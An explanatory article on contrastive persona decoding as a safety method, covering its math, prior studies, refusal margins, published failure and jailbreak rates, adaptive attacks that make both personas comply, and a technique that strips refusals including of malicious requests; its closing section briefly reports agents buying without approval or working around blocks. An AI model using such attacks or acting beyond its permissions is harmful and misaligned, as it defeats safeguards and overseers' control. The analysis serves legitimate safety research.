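# Does contrastive persona decoding make preference-trained assistants safer?

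## What is contrastive persona decoding, and what has preference training already done?

Contrastive persona decoding steers a language model as it writes, without retraining it. At every step, the model processes the same request twice, once with instructions describing a wanted character and once with instructions describing an unwanted one. The program running the model uses the difference between the two results to pick the next word, making words typical of the unwanted character less likely. Researchers have tried using the method to make chatbots refuse harmful requests more reliably. Most chatbots have already been trained for this, so it is unclear how much the steering adds.

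In *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) told a chat model to play a six-year-old child and asked it for the melting point of iron. The model answered 1,538 degrees Celsius, which few six-year-olds would know. When they steered the model away from its usual manner as a helpful assistant, the reply stayed in character. In safety work, the helpful assistant is instead the wanted character, and the one subtracted is an assistant that will help with anything.

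### How a model picks the next word

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. From everything written so far it computes a raw score, the logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. For token i with logit zᵢ,

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. Adding ten to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. If one token's logit is 1 higher than another's, that token is about 2.7 times as likely as the other.

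A decoding method then chooses the next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, usually after excluding the least likely tokens. Either way, the chosen token is added to the text and the model computes new logits from the result, so opening a reply with "Sure" makes some continuations much more likely than others.

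The logits also depend on the text before the user's message. A system prompt is an instruction placed there that tells the model what role to play, and the character the model then writes as is its persona. Changing the system prompt therefore changes every logit that follows.

### What preference training changes

A language model trained only on web text continues documents. Developers usually then tune it on example conversations, which teaches it to follow instructions. Preference training comes after that and uses comparisons between answers. The difference between these last two stages matters when interpreting the evidence, because several models in the steering literature were tuned on conversations but not preference-trained.

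In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to a request and mark the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns from these marks to score any answer. The developers then use the reward model to score answers written by the chat model, and adjust the chat model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable, normally with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. If the raters preferred a refusal to a recipe for a weapon, training raises the logits of a refusal's opening words after requests for such recipes. Because the change is in the weights, some of it is present under any system prompt, or none.

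Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without the reward model and the reinforcement learning. It needs only the pairs of answers and a frozen copy of the starting model. For a request x with preferred answer w and rejected answer l, training reduces the loss

−log σ( β [ log π(w|x)/π₀(w|x) − log π(l|x)/π₀(l|x) ] ),

where π is the model in training, π₀ the frozen copy, σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β a setting that limits the drift from the copy. In words, the preferred answer has to gain probability relative to the rejected one, measured against where both started. A subtraction of bad from good is already at work in that formula. The developers perform it once, during training, and the weights keep the result.

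In constitution-based training, a model does much of the judging. In the version Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2022, a model first criticised and rewrote its own answers according to written principles, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the rewritten answers. A model then compared pairs of answers using such principles, and its harmlessness judgments replaced human labels in training the reward model. People still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness. The rest of the procedure is ordinary reinforcement learning.

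These methods all train the model in the same direction over a very large number of requests, so it writes as much the same character almost everywhere, one that is articulate, well informed, eager to help, and unwilling to help with certain things. Dong and colleagues describe this as a strong prior that resists conflicting instructions. To measure the resistance, they told chat models to imitate a student who is weak at maths and then gave them maths problems. Qwen-2.5-14B still solved 91% of them, against 92.5% when told to play a strong student. Steering at the highest strength they tested lowered the weak student's score to 11%.

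The pull is stronger in some models than in others. Without steering, the weak-student prompt took Llama-3.1-8B down to 43% and Olmo-3.1-32B to 19%, so an ordinary system prompt caused much of the drop in those two models. The experiment also tested only competence in a role. Trained refusals may plausibly be just as hard to dislodge, but the experiment doesn't show this.

### Two prompts and one subtraction

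The version of the method most relevant to safety comes from Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *ROSE Doesn't Do That*. Its steps are short:

1. Write two system prompts, one safe and one reversed, and put each in front of the user's request.
2. Run the model once on each version (two forward passes) and take the next-token logits: z⁺ from the safe version, z⁻ from the reversed one.
3. Compute z⁺ − αz⁻.
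4. Apply softmax and choose a token.
5. Append that token to both versions and go back to step 2, until the reply is complete.

The negative persona is the character behind z⁻, and α is the contrast strength. Zhong and colleagues took their safe prompt from Llama 2, Meta's chat model. It describes a helpful, respectful and honest assistant whose answers contain nothing harmful. Their preferred reversed prompt describes a flattering, dishonest assistant that must answer every question and ignores moral and legal constraints. They set α to 0.5 for written answers.

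They use the example of a user asking how to make a bomb. In the version below, the reply has only two possible first words, for simplicity, and the logits are invented.

| First word | Safe prompt | Reversed prompt | After subtraction, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Sorry | 2.6 | 1.0 | 2.1 |

Under the safe prompt alone "Sure" has a probability of about 60%, and greedy decoding would pick it. After the subtraction "Sorry" has 75%.

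In the last step of the algorithm, both versions receive the same token, so the negative persona never writes a harmful answer of its own. Its logits only predict what that character would write next, given the reply so far, including any refusal already under way.

Dong and colleagues use a different formula, z⁺ + γ(z⁺ − z⁻), in which γ = 0 gives ordinary decoding under the wanted prompt and γ = 1 gives 2z⁺ − z⁻. A value of α in one study is therefore not comparable with the same value of γ in another. Neither formula includes a term for harm. The prompts alone set the direction, so the same arithmetic can push a model towards its assistant persona or away from it.

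### Where the method came from

The idea of subtracting a bad writer's preferences predates chat assistants. In *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021) put a sentence before a text saying that what followed contained, for example, rude or disrespectful language. They compared the model's word probabilities with and without the sentence. Their method then lowered the probability of each word the sentence had made more likely, with larger reductions for larger differences, and left the weight of all other words unchanged. On 1,225 prompts chosen because they tend to provoke toxic text, the share of toxic continuations from GPT2-XL, as measured by an automatic classifier, fell from 61.1% to 29.5% at the strongest setting. On 100 of those prompts, human raters found less toxicity to begin with but a similar proportional drop, from 39.0% to 19.7%.

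Schick and colleagues considered simply asking the model for clean text. One of their reasons against it was that language models of the time handled negation badly, so a prompt containing "does not contain a threat" would still bring up threats. That objection was fair for GPT-2 but is much weaker for a chat model tuned to follow instructions, and a present-day test has to allow for that.

*DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021), published the same year, used separate models instead of a prompt. The team tuned one copy of GPT-2 on about 160,000 comments that annotators had marked as toxic (the "anti-expert") and another on non-toxic comments (the "expert"). They added α(z⁺ − z⁻) to the logits z of an ordinary GPT-2 Large, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the logits of the expert and anti-expert, and α = 2. They then drew 25 continuations for each of 10,000 innocuous prompts. The chance that at least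 one of the 25 was toxic fell from 0.520 to 0.128. Without a separate expert it fell to 0.191, so most of the reduction came from subtracting the anti-expert's logits.

The word "contrastive" comes from a separate line of work. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) aimed to improve generated prose by reducing repetition and drift off topic. Small models have these faults more than large ones, so the method subtracts the log-probabilities of a small "amateur" model from those of a large "expert" one. Subtraction alone can favor very unlikely tokens. In one passage, the nonsense token "NetMessage" had a probability of about three in a billion under the large model, yet it scored highest because its probability under the small model was even lower. The method therefore allows only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's probability under the large model. The five-step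 algorithm above has no such filter.

*Instructive Decoding* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2023) dropped the second model and instead ran one model under both the real instruction and a spoiled one, subtracting a share of the second set of logits from the first. The most useful spoiled instruction overall was to always respond with the opposite of what the user asks. The gains were modest (on one 3-billion-parameter model, a score for overlap with reference answers rose from 45.36 to 46.69) and were in accuracy on unfamiliar tasks, not safety. Zhong and colleagues turned this into a safety method by reversing the system prompt instead of the task instruction. *Adversarial Contrastive Decoding* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) kept the subtraction but replaced both handwritten prompts with ones found by optimisation.

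The large early reductions in toxicity are weak evidence of how well the method would work on a preference-trained assistant. GPT-2 had no preference training, and it produced at least one toxic continuation for roughly half of the innocuous prompts in the *DExperts* test. A fall of 39 percentage points is possible only from a starting rate that high. The task was also different, since GPT-2 was continuing snippets of web text rather than responding to requests.

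Even in recent work, the most striking before-and-after pairs come from models without safety training. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which a user asks how to use fear to manipulate voters. The unsteered model urges responsibility but then lists four tactics, while the steered model apologises and declines. The model was a version of Llama 3 that its makers had tuned on conversations with the safety examples removed. The example shows that the subtraction works, but on a model that had nearly all of its safety still to gain.

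### What to compare it with

We want to know the marginal benefit of steering, which is how much safer a preference-trained assistant becomes with steering than without it, under the same safe system prompt. Both conditions need that prompt because steering always includes one, and a safe prompt can have a large effect by itself.

Zhong and colleagues put 200 harmful questions to Alpaca-7B, a model with instruction tuning but no preference training, and had ChatGPT judge the answers. With no system prompt, 25% of the answers were harmless. The safe prompt raised this to 69%, and adding steering raised it to 76.5%. The prompt therefore added 44 percentage points with almost no extra computation, while steering added 7.5, or 15 of the 200 questions. Comparing the first figure with the last would wrongly credit steering with the whole 51.5-point gain.

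There are two valid ways to express such a gain. Let f₀ be the failure rate of the model with the safe prompt and f₁ the rate once steering is added. The absolute gain is f₀ − f₁, and the share of remaining harm removed is (f₀ − f₁)/f₀. For Alpaca-7B, f₀ is 31% and f₁ is 23.5%, so the absolute gain is 7.5 points and the share is about 24%. Suppose a well-trained assistant fails on 2% of harmful requests without steering and 1% with it. The absolute gain is only 1 point, but the share is 50%. Steering helps this assistant less than Alpaca-7B by the first measure and more by the second, so a reader who sees only one figure could misjudge the method.

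A strict comparison varies only the subtraction and keeps the same weights, safe prompt wording, rule for choosing tokens and judge. Published experiments do not always do this. Zhao and colleagues' main baseline uses a handwritten safe prompt, while their steered model uses an optimised one, so the difference between them reflects both the subtraction and a better prompt.

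## Why would the gain shrink as training improves?

The arithmetic for a single token gives two reasons why steering adds less to a well-trained model. First, the model already refuses most harmful requests under the safe prompt, so few failures remain to remove. Second, training changes weights that both prompts rely on, so the model may also refuse under the reversed prompt, which leaves a smaller difference for steering to amplify. By the same arithmetic, steering can make the model less safe if it refuses much more firmly under the reversed prompt than under the safe one.

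### Two formulas with the same ranking

Zhong and colleagues score each token by z⁺ − αz⁻, and Dong and colleagues by z⁺ + γ(z⁺ − z⁻). Collecting terms turns the γ formula into (1 + γ)z⁺ − γz⁻. Dividing that by 1 + γ gives

z⁺ − [γ/(1 + γ)] z⁻,

which is the α formula with α = γ/(1 + γ). Dividing every score by the same positive number does not change which score is highest. For any α below 1, greedy decoding therefore picks the same token under both formulas when

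γ = α/(1 − α).

An α of 0.5 corresponds to γ = 1, and γ = 2 corresponds to an α of about 0.67.

The formulas give different results once the program samples. At matching settings, the scores from the α formula are 1 − α times those from the γ formula. This has the same effect as multiplying the sampling temperature, the number that divides the logits before softmax, by 1/(1 − α). An α of 0.5 therefore doubles the temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely.

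The effect is easiest to see where the two prompts make no difference, for instance halfway through a common phrase. z⁺ then equals z⁻, so the γ formula returns z⁺ unchanged, while the α formula with α = 0.5 returns half of z⁺. If the model gives the right next token a probability of 99% and one wrong token 1%, halving z⁺ raises the wrong token's probability to about 9%. Errors at that rate would soon spoil a long answer, whether or not the request was harmful.

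The 1 + γ factor keeps the strength of the penalty separate from the sampling temperature. *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023) includes the same factor in its formula for this reason. Zhong and colleagues avoided mixing penalty strength with temperature by decoding greedily, as did Zhao and colleagues. A developer who copied their α of 0.5 into a chatbot that samples would be using a setup that neither team tested.

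### Why α above 1 breaks the output

At α = 1 the score is z⁺ − z⁻, so it depends only on the difference between the prompts. The original contrastive decoding subtracted at full weight, as the formula in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) shows, and it needed its filter to keep tokens like "NetMessage" from being chosen.

When α is above 1, the token ranking reverses wherever the two prompts agree. If z⁺ = z⁻, the score becomes (1 − α)z⁺, a negative multiple of the original, so the most probable token gets the lowest score. Much of any reply consists of tokens on which a safe and a harmful assistant would agree, such as the second half of a long word. The γ formula cannot cause this reversal, because even a very large γ corresponds to an α just below 1.

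In practice, the useful range of α ends somewhat below 1. Zhong and colleagues tested nine values on Alpaca-7B, from −0.5 to 1.1. The score on a safety classification test rose steadily up to 0.7 but was worse at 1.1, which they attribute to disturbed logits on ordinary tokens. Zhao and colleagues also saw safety rise and then fall as α grew, and they recommend 0.4 or 0.5.

### The subtraction as a reward

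Let p⁺ and p⁻ be a token's probabilities under the safe and the reversed prompt. After softmax, the γ formula gives each token a probability proportional to

p⁺ · (p⁺/p⁻)^γ.

*Chain-of-Thought Augmentation with Logit Contrast for Enhanced Reasoning in Language Models* (2024) uses the same product to contrast a good reasoning prompt with a poor one. The first factor, p⁺, is the token's ordinary probability under the safe prompt. The ratio raises the weight of tokens that are more likely under the safe prompt than under the reversed one. If a token is twice as likely under the safe prompt, its weight doubles at γ = 1 and quadruples at γ = 2.

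Preference training aims at a distribution of the same shape. RLHF looks for a model whose answers earn a high average reward, minus β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. *Drift* (2025) gives the best possible solution. It makes the probability of a whole answer y to a request x proportional to

π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β),

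where π₀ is the starting model and r is the reward. Substituting p⁺ for π₀, log(p⁺/p⁻) for r and 1/γ for β produces the steering product. Steering therefore resembles one more round of preference training, carried out while the model writes. The safe-prompted model is its starting point and the log-ratio is its reward.

Researchers call this kind of reward implicit because they compute it from two sets of probabilities instead of training a reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) relies on the same idea, and *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) derives the log-ratios in the DPO loss from the RLHF solution. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) extends the argument to contrastive decoding, where the contrastive term equals a token's implicit reward up to a scaling factor. *EXACT* (2026) takes both sets of probabilities from one model, with and without an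 added prompt, which is very close to the situation here.

An RLHF reward model learns from people who looked at what the answers contained, but the log-ratio only measures how much more typical an answer is of the safe persona than of the reversed one. If both personas would give a harmful answer with the same probability, its log-ratio is zero however harmful it is, so steering cannot correct the mistake.

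Choosing γ involves the same compromise as choosing β. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) explains that a large β keeps the trained model so close to its starting point that alignment has little effect, while a small β makes it overfit the reward, so it can lose coherence or drift off topic. A high γ corresponds to a small β. Dong and colleagues' results on IFEval, a test of precise formatting instructions, fit this comparison. Strict accuracy rose in all five models at γ = 1, but at γ = 2 it was below the unsteered level in four of them.

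### Why the match is inexact

The RLHF solution assigns probabilities to whole answers. Using it directly would require adding up the weights of every possible answer, which is usually infeasible. Steering instead makes the probabilities add up to one at each token, which only requires a sum over the vocabulary.

This shortcut relies on a log-ratio for one token, which doesn't account for the rest of the answer. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) describes the exact solution, in which the best next token depends on the expected reward after choosing it. For this reason, the method in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) uses a value function, which estimates from an unfinished answer how good the finished one will be.

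Suppose, as an invented example, that a reply to a harmful request opens with "Sure" half the time and "I" the other half under either prompt. After "Sure", both personas always comply. After "I", the safe persona continues with "cannot" 80% of the time and the reversed persona 20%, and otherwise the next word is "can". Without steering, the safe persona refuses in 40% of cases.

With γ = 1, steering doesn't change the probabilities for the first word, because they are the same for both personas. After "I", it raises the probability of "cannot" from 80% to about 98%. But half of all replies have already started with "Sure", so the overall refusal rate is only 49%. The exact solution for the same reward would refuse 75% of the time, because it would make "I" more likely as the first word. Steering therefore misses most of the available gain here.

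### The refusal margin

We can see how training affects the gain by reducing the choice to two tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that begins a compliant answer. The refusal margin m is the logit of the refusal token minus that of the compliance token. The probability of refusing is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), so a margin of 0 gives 50%, 2 gives 88% and 6 gives 99.75%.

Write m⁺ for the margin under the safe prompt and m⁻ for the margin under the reversed one. The α formula produces a steered margin of m⁺ − αm⁻, and greedy decoding refuses when

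m⁺ > αm⁻.

The table applies this to four cases with invented margins. Its last column uses the γ formula with γ = 1, which gives the same greedy choices without raising the temperature.

| Case | m⁺ | m⁻ | Steered margin, α = 0.5 | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate, α = 0.5 | Refusal rate, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly trained model | −0.4 | −3 | 1.1 | 40% | 75% | 90% |
| Well-trained model | 6 | −1 | 6.5 | 99.75% | 99.85% | above 99.99% |
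| Jailbroken model | −4 | −5 | −1.5 | 2% | 18% | 5% |
| Negative persona refuses | 2 | 5 | −0.5 | 88% | 38% | 27% |

Under the α formula, steering adds −αm⁻ to the margin, so the size of the push depends only on the negative persona. The weakly trained model's negative persona complies readily, which produces a push of 1.5 logits and switches greedy decoding from complying to refusing. The well-trained model gets a push of only 0.5 because the reversed prompt doesn't remove all of its trained caution.

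However, the smaller push explains little of the drop in absolute gain. If the well-trained model had received the full 1.5 logits, its refusal rate would have risen from 99.75% to 99.94%, a gain of 0.2 points. One extra logit adds about 25 points near a refusal rate of 50%, but less than a fifth of a point at 99.75%. Because the model already refuses that request 99.75% of the time, no safeguard could add more than a quarter of a point.

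The share of remaining harm removed follows a different pattern. In the α column, it is 58% for the weakly trained model and 39% for the well-trained one. In the γ column, it is nearly 100% for the well-trained model, because the γ formula also amplifies the safe persona's already large margin. Two teams sampling with different formulas could therefore report very different shares for the same model and prompts.

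These figures don't carry over directly to a real test, because the 0.25% failure rate in the table comes from unlucky draws on one request. Greedy decoding involves no random draws, so an assistant that fails on 2% of a test set complies with the same few requests every time. On each of those requests, its margin is negative at some decisive token. Steering can improve the result only on those requests, so the average gain depends on how many of them resemble the weakly trained case and how many resemble the jailbroken one.

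In the jailbroken case, an attack has pushed both margins far down. Greedy decoding complies both before and after steering. Most of the rise from 2% to 18% under sampling comes from the higher temperature, and the γ formula reaches only 5%. For greedy decoding to refuse this request at α = 0.5, the negative persona's margin would have to be below −8. If the attack had lowered only the safe persona's margin and left the negative persona's at the well-trained model's −1, the steered margin would be −3.5, and steering would help even less.

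Steering therefore helps most on requests where the safe persona is nearly undecided and the negative persona strongly favors complying. This agrees with Zhong and colleagues' finding that the gain from subtracting a reversed prompt correlates with the harm that prompt causes by itself. It also agrees with Zhao and colleagues' comparison of stronger and weaker prompt pairs. Preference training makes the safe persona favor refusal by a wider margin on ordinary harmful requests, which shrinks the gain. If it also moves the negative persona toward refusal, the gain shrinks further.

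It is unclear how much harmful content training removes from the model itself. *Who's asking?* (Yuan, Guerard and Lepori, 2024) reports that such content persists inside safety-tuned models even when their replies are safe, so a reversed prompt may still bring some of it out.

*Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured the perplexity of five stock refusals to harmless questions containing alarming words, with and without a safety prompt. Lower perplexity means that the model assigns the text a higher probability. For Llama-2-7B-chat, which was trained with RLHF, the safety prompt lowered perplexity from 83.0 to 21.9, making each token of a refusal nearly four times as likely on average. For Vicuna-7B, a chat model that learned from example conversations, the prompt lowered perplexity from 35.9 to 26.8, a factor of only 1.3.

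So the RLHF-trained model's refusals depended more on the prompt than Vicuna's did. This is some evidence that training doesn't always make the two personas more alike. But the questions were harmless, and the prompt was compared with no prompt, which is a milder contrast than comparing it with a prompt that demands harmful answers.

### When the negative persona refuses

In the last case in the table, the model refuses more firmly under the reversed prompt than under the safe one. This could happen if the reversed prompt triggers trained caution. Zhao and colleagues' handwritten version, for example, describes a "threatful and harmful assistant" whose answers may include illegal content, and a well-trained model might treat any request that follows it as suspect. Subtracting the reversed prompt's logits then lowers the score of the refusal, and the refusal rate falls from 88% to 38%.

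How easily the model loses a refusal depends on the decoding rule. With greedy decoding and α = 0.5, it loses one only if the negative persona's margin (m⁻) is more than twice the safe persona's (m⁺), so a negative persona that refuses as firmly as the safe one doesn't cause this. With sampling, any positive m⁻ lowers the refusal rate under the α formula, while under the γ formula m⁻ has to exceed m⁺.

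No published experiment seems to isolate a harmful persona that itself refuses. The nearest evidence comes from Shi and colleagues, who deliberately subtracted a cautious persona to reduce over-refusal. They used the model without a system prompt as the wanted persona and the same model with a safety prompt as the unwanted one. At the setting they recommend, their formula is equivalent to the γ formula with γ = 1.5.

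Llama-2-7B-chat refused 54.4% of the harmless questions in XSTest with the safety prompt and 38.0% without it. XSTest pairs innocent and dangerous uses of the same words. Subtracting the safety-prompted logits lowered the refusal rate to 10.0%. Shi and colleagues also compared answers to dangerous questions and judged the steered models almost as safe as the originals.

A later comparison was less favourable. In *Please refuse to answer me!*, Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) reran the method on three newer models with greedy decoding and averaged the refusal rates over three sets of malicious requests.

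| Model | Refusal of malicious requests, unsteered | After subtracting the safety-prompted persona |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 99.28% | 91.51% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 99.71% | 94.54% |
| Qwen3 8B | 99.44% | 93.38% |

Refusal rates fell by 5 to 8 points, but failures were so rare at the start that failure rates grew at least elevenfold. The choice of test sets may explain much of the disagreement between Qi and colleagues and Shi and colleagues. Both teams used the dangerous half of XSTest, where Qi and colleagues saw refusals fall by no more than 2 points. Most of the drop came from their other two sets, and on one of them Llama 3's refusal rate fell from 99% to 85%.

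Qi and colleagues also reported opening-word probabilities for Qwen3-8B, which refused a harmless question that used "kill" in the video-game sense. "I", which began the refusal, had a probability of 60.8%, while "Kill", which would have begun an answer, had 0.87%, a margin of about 4.2 logits. After the team isolated the effect of a prompt telling the model to refuse everything and subtracted it heavily, "Kill" rose to 90% and "I" fell to practically zero. Answering was right for that question, but the same subtraction would also weaken a justified refusal.

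These experiments confirm that subtracting a refusing persona removes refusals from preference-trained models, including refusals of malicious requests. But that persona was designed to be cautious, so the experiments don't measure how often a prompt written to sound harmful makes a trained model refuse more firmly than a safe prompt does.

One of Dong and colleagues' results may be an example of that. They used OffTopicEval, which tests whether a model told to act as a specialist, such as a medical assistant, refuses questions outside its field. When the negative persona was an overly helpful assistant that answers everything regardless of its role, Qwen-2.5-7B's refusal rate on off-topic questions fell from 65.5% to 54.9% at γ = 1. With an ordinary helpful assistant as the negative persona, which is less explicitly unwanted, the rate rose to 76.2%. The other four models refused more off-topic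 questions with the overly helpful persona, but three of them refused fewer of the questions written to trick the model into answering.

Because the models decoded greedily, the margin rule implies that a refusal can turn into an answer at γ = 1 only if the negative persona favoured the original word by more than twice the safe persona's margin at the first word where the two replies differ. The "overly helpful" persona must therefore have strongly favoured some of the words in those refusals. Dong and colleagues did not test why. The replies may have differed only in phrasing at that word. Qwen-2.5-7B also accepted many more questions within its field after steering (72.4%, up from 53.3%), so it may simply have become more likely to answer any question.

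## How much harmful output do trained assistants still produce?

Trained assistants now produce almost no toxic text in ordinary use, and those with published figures comply with roughly 0.2% to 3% of plainly harmful requests. Jailbreaks, inputs written to get around a model's refusals, still succeed far more often. The failure rate that steering has to reduce therefore depends on which of these three a test measures, and an improvement on one is weak evidence of improvement on the others.

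### Toxic text

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) measured how often Meta's models wrote toxic text before and after chat training. The models continued prompts about minority groups from the ToxiGen dataset, and a classifier labelled each continuation as toxic or not. The four base models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, wrote toxic text for 21% to 26% of the prompts, and the chat versions for at most 0.02%.

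Steering could therefore remove only about two toxic replies in 10,000, on prompts chosen to provoke them. Llama 2's chat training included example conversations as well as RLHF, so preference training alone doesn't explain the low rate, but steering starts from the same baseline whichever stage produced it.

A toxicity classifier detects hateful or abusive language, so it will not flag politely worded instructions for making a weapon. Measuring how often an assistant gives harmful instructions like these requires a different test.

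### Plainly harmful requests

Developers publish their safety tests in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's standard test sends the model single requests that violate the company's usage policy and measures how often the replies are harmless. The *Claude 4.1 System Card* (August 2025) reports a rate of 98.76% ± 0.29 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1. If that margin is a 95% interval and the replies were independent, the test used about 5,600 replies.

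| Model | Harmless rate | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.27% | 2.73% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 98.76% | 1.24% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.78% | 0.22% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 97.84% | 2.16% |

The Opus 4.5 figure comes from a commentary, *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, which calls the test saturated. The Mythos Preview figure, from a third-party summary of that model's card titled *Section 8*, is about ten times the Opus 4.5 failure rate. Some of the difference may come from a category for illegal and controlled substances that Anthropic added before testing Mythos Preview.

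Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, had a slightly lower harmless rate than Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. In longer conversations, the newer model improved on biological weapons but got worse on surveillance and influence operations. So failures don't fall steadily from one model to the next, and they cluster in particular topics. This clustering matters because steering can't correct failures on a topic that both personas handle alike.

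The system prompt also affects the baseline, as it did for Alpaca-7B. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the claude.ai system prompt than through the API with no system prompt.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both responded to saturated safety tests by using harder ones. Anthropic added a set of more difficult harmful requests with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The main test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) consists of difficult conversations from real use, chosen because earlier models handled them badly. OpenAI warns that error rates on this test don't represent ordinary traffic. A steering method has more failures to correct on such a test, so its absolute gain would look larger than the improvement users would notice.

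Specialists can also write requests that are harder to classify. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on a set of biology questions, some of which it had marked for refusal. With its external safeguards on, Astra failed to refuse 17.1% of the marked questions, about half the rate of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (33.8%). But the share of benign questions blocked rose from 1% to 4.7%. The 17.1% is not a rate of dangerous answers, because unrefused answers vary a lot in how risky they are, as SecureBio noted in its earlier assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol.

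### Jailbreaks

OpenAI's test of known jailbreaks leaves out the classifiers and other safeguards that surround its models in production. This makes it a good baseline for steering, which also acts on the model's own reply. The prompts were written by attacker models that had been instructed to defeat earlier GPT models. The table gives attack success rates, which are 100% minus OpenAI's published refusal rates. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna are cheaper models related to Astra.

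| Subject of the request | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 94.2% | 2.7% | 14.2% | 26.2% |
| Biology, severe | 89.7% | 1.8% | 18.7% | 27.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 78.4% | 5.3% | 10.5% | 23.0% |
| Violence, severe | 51.7% | 1.7% | 9.5% | 10.7% |
| Cyber | 41.0% | 8.5% | 20.2% | 12.5% |

The widths of OpenAI's 95% intervals imply roughly 350 to 400 prompts per category, which is easily enough to show that Astra beats GPT-5.6 Sol. But the comparison somewhat favors Astra. The attackers had targeted older models, so GPT-5.6 Sol's figures are worse than they would be on ordinary traffic, and Astra had the advantage of coming afterwards. OpenAI tried to limit this advantage by taking half of the prompts from an attacker that had supplied none of Astra's training data. OpenAI also thinks some of Luna's resistance may come from refusing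 too much in general.

A fixed list of prompts also can't adapt to the model's replies. In a second test, OpenAI used attackers that read each reply and changed their approach over several turns. The model passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of a set number of attempts. Astra did better than earlier models on this test, but *GPT-6 Astra The System Card, Alignment and What Comes Next*, a critical commentary, points out that its worst-case rate is still far from 100%.

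Even a low success rate per attempt can give an attacker a good chance of success over repeated attempts. If each attempt has a 1.7% chance of success, Astra's lowest figure in the table, and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 50 times has a 58% chance of succeeding at least once. If steering halved the rate per attempt, that chance would fall to 35%, but the attacker could raise it back to 58% by trying about 100 times. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each refusal will do better than this.

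For a determined attacker, the effort an attack takes may be a more informative measure than its success rate. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 says its experts found universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests, in every system they tested. But the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose from about 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two models released six months apart. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated search for weaknesses in Astra used 200,000 GPU-hours, counting only Astra's own computation. The search found additional jailbreaks that produced help with writing exploits, and OpenAI added mitigations for them. Four outside companies found none that met OpenAI's severity criteria. Both searches targeted the model together with its safeguards, so they don't show how hard the model alone would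 be to break.

Published defences have a poor record against attackers who know about them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and related attacks. Most had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

That study did not cover persona steering, but its lesson applies here too. An attacker who knows that a service subtracts a harmful persona can look for inputs that make both personas more likely to comply, as in the jailbroken case in the earlier table of refusal margins. A low success rate for a fixed list of attacks collected before steering existed would not rule out such inputs.

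### The baseline for outside users

Steering requires the logits for the whole vocabulary under both prompts and control over which token comes next. OpenAI and Anthropic could do this with their own models. Outside users mostly can't, so they would apply the method to open-weight models, which they can run themselves. For these users, the failure rates of Astra and Opus 5.5 are mainly useful as a sign of what training can achieve.

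Small open-weight models already handle plainly harmful requests about as well as closed models do. The three unsteered models in Qi and colleagues' comparison each refused more than 99% of malicious requests, so even a perfect safeguard could raise their refusal rates by less than one percentage point. A reply that doesn't refuse may still be harmless, so the possible safety improvement may be even smaller.

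Trained assistants can produce much more harmful output when jailbroken. In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, evaluated DeepSeek's open-weight models. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang and colleagues at Cisco (2025) attacked eight open-weight models over several turns of conversation and succeeded between 26% and 93% of the time, depending on the model. Their single-turn attacks succeeded between a tenth and half as often.

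Both studies cover models that are now at least a year old, and newer ones may resist jailbreaks better. Still, a spread from 26% to 93% suggests that how a developer trained a model matters more than whether its weights are public. It also means that steering has the most failures left to prevent when open-weight models are jailbroken. Many people who run such models have no other safeguard, because the classifiers that OpenAI and Anthropic use don't come with the weights.

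Steering also helps only if the person running the model isn't the one attacking it. A company that runs an open-weight chatbot can steer it to protect against misuse by its users, but someone who downloads the weights to do harm will leave the steering out.

### Agents that exceed their instructions

The tests so far all measure whether a model helps someone with a harmful request. An agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, can also do damage when the request is harmless. It might buy something without approval, or work around a block it should have respected. OpenAI attributes such behaviour in coding mainly to overeagerness and to reading instructions too permissively. Refusal benchmarks don't measure this behaviour, because the request itself is one the model should accept.

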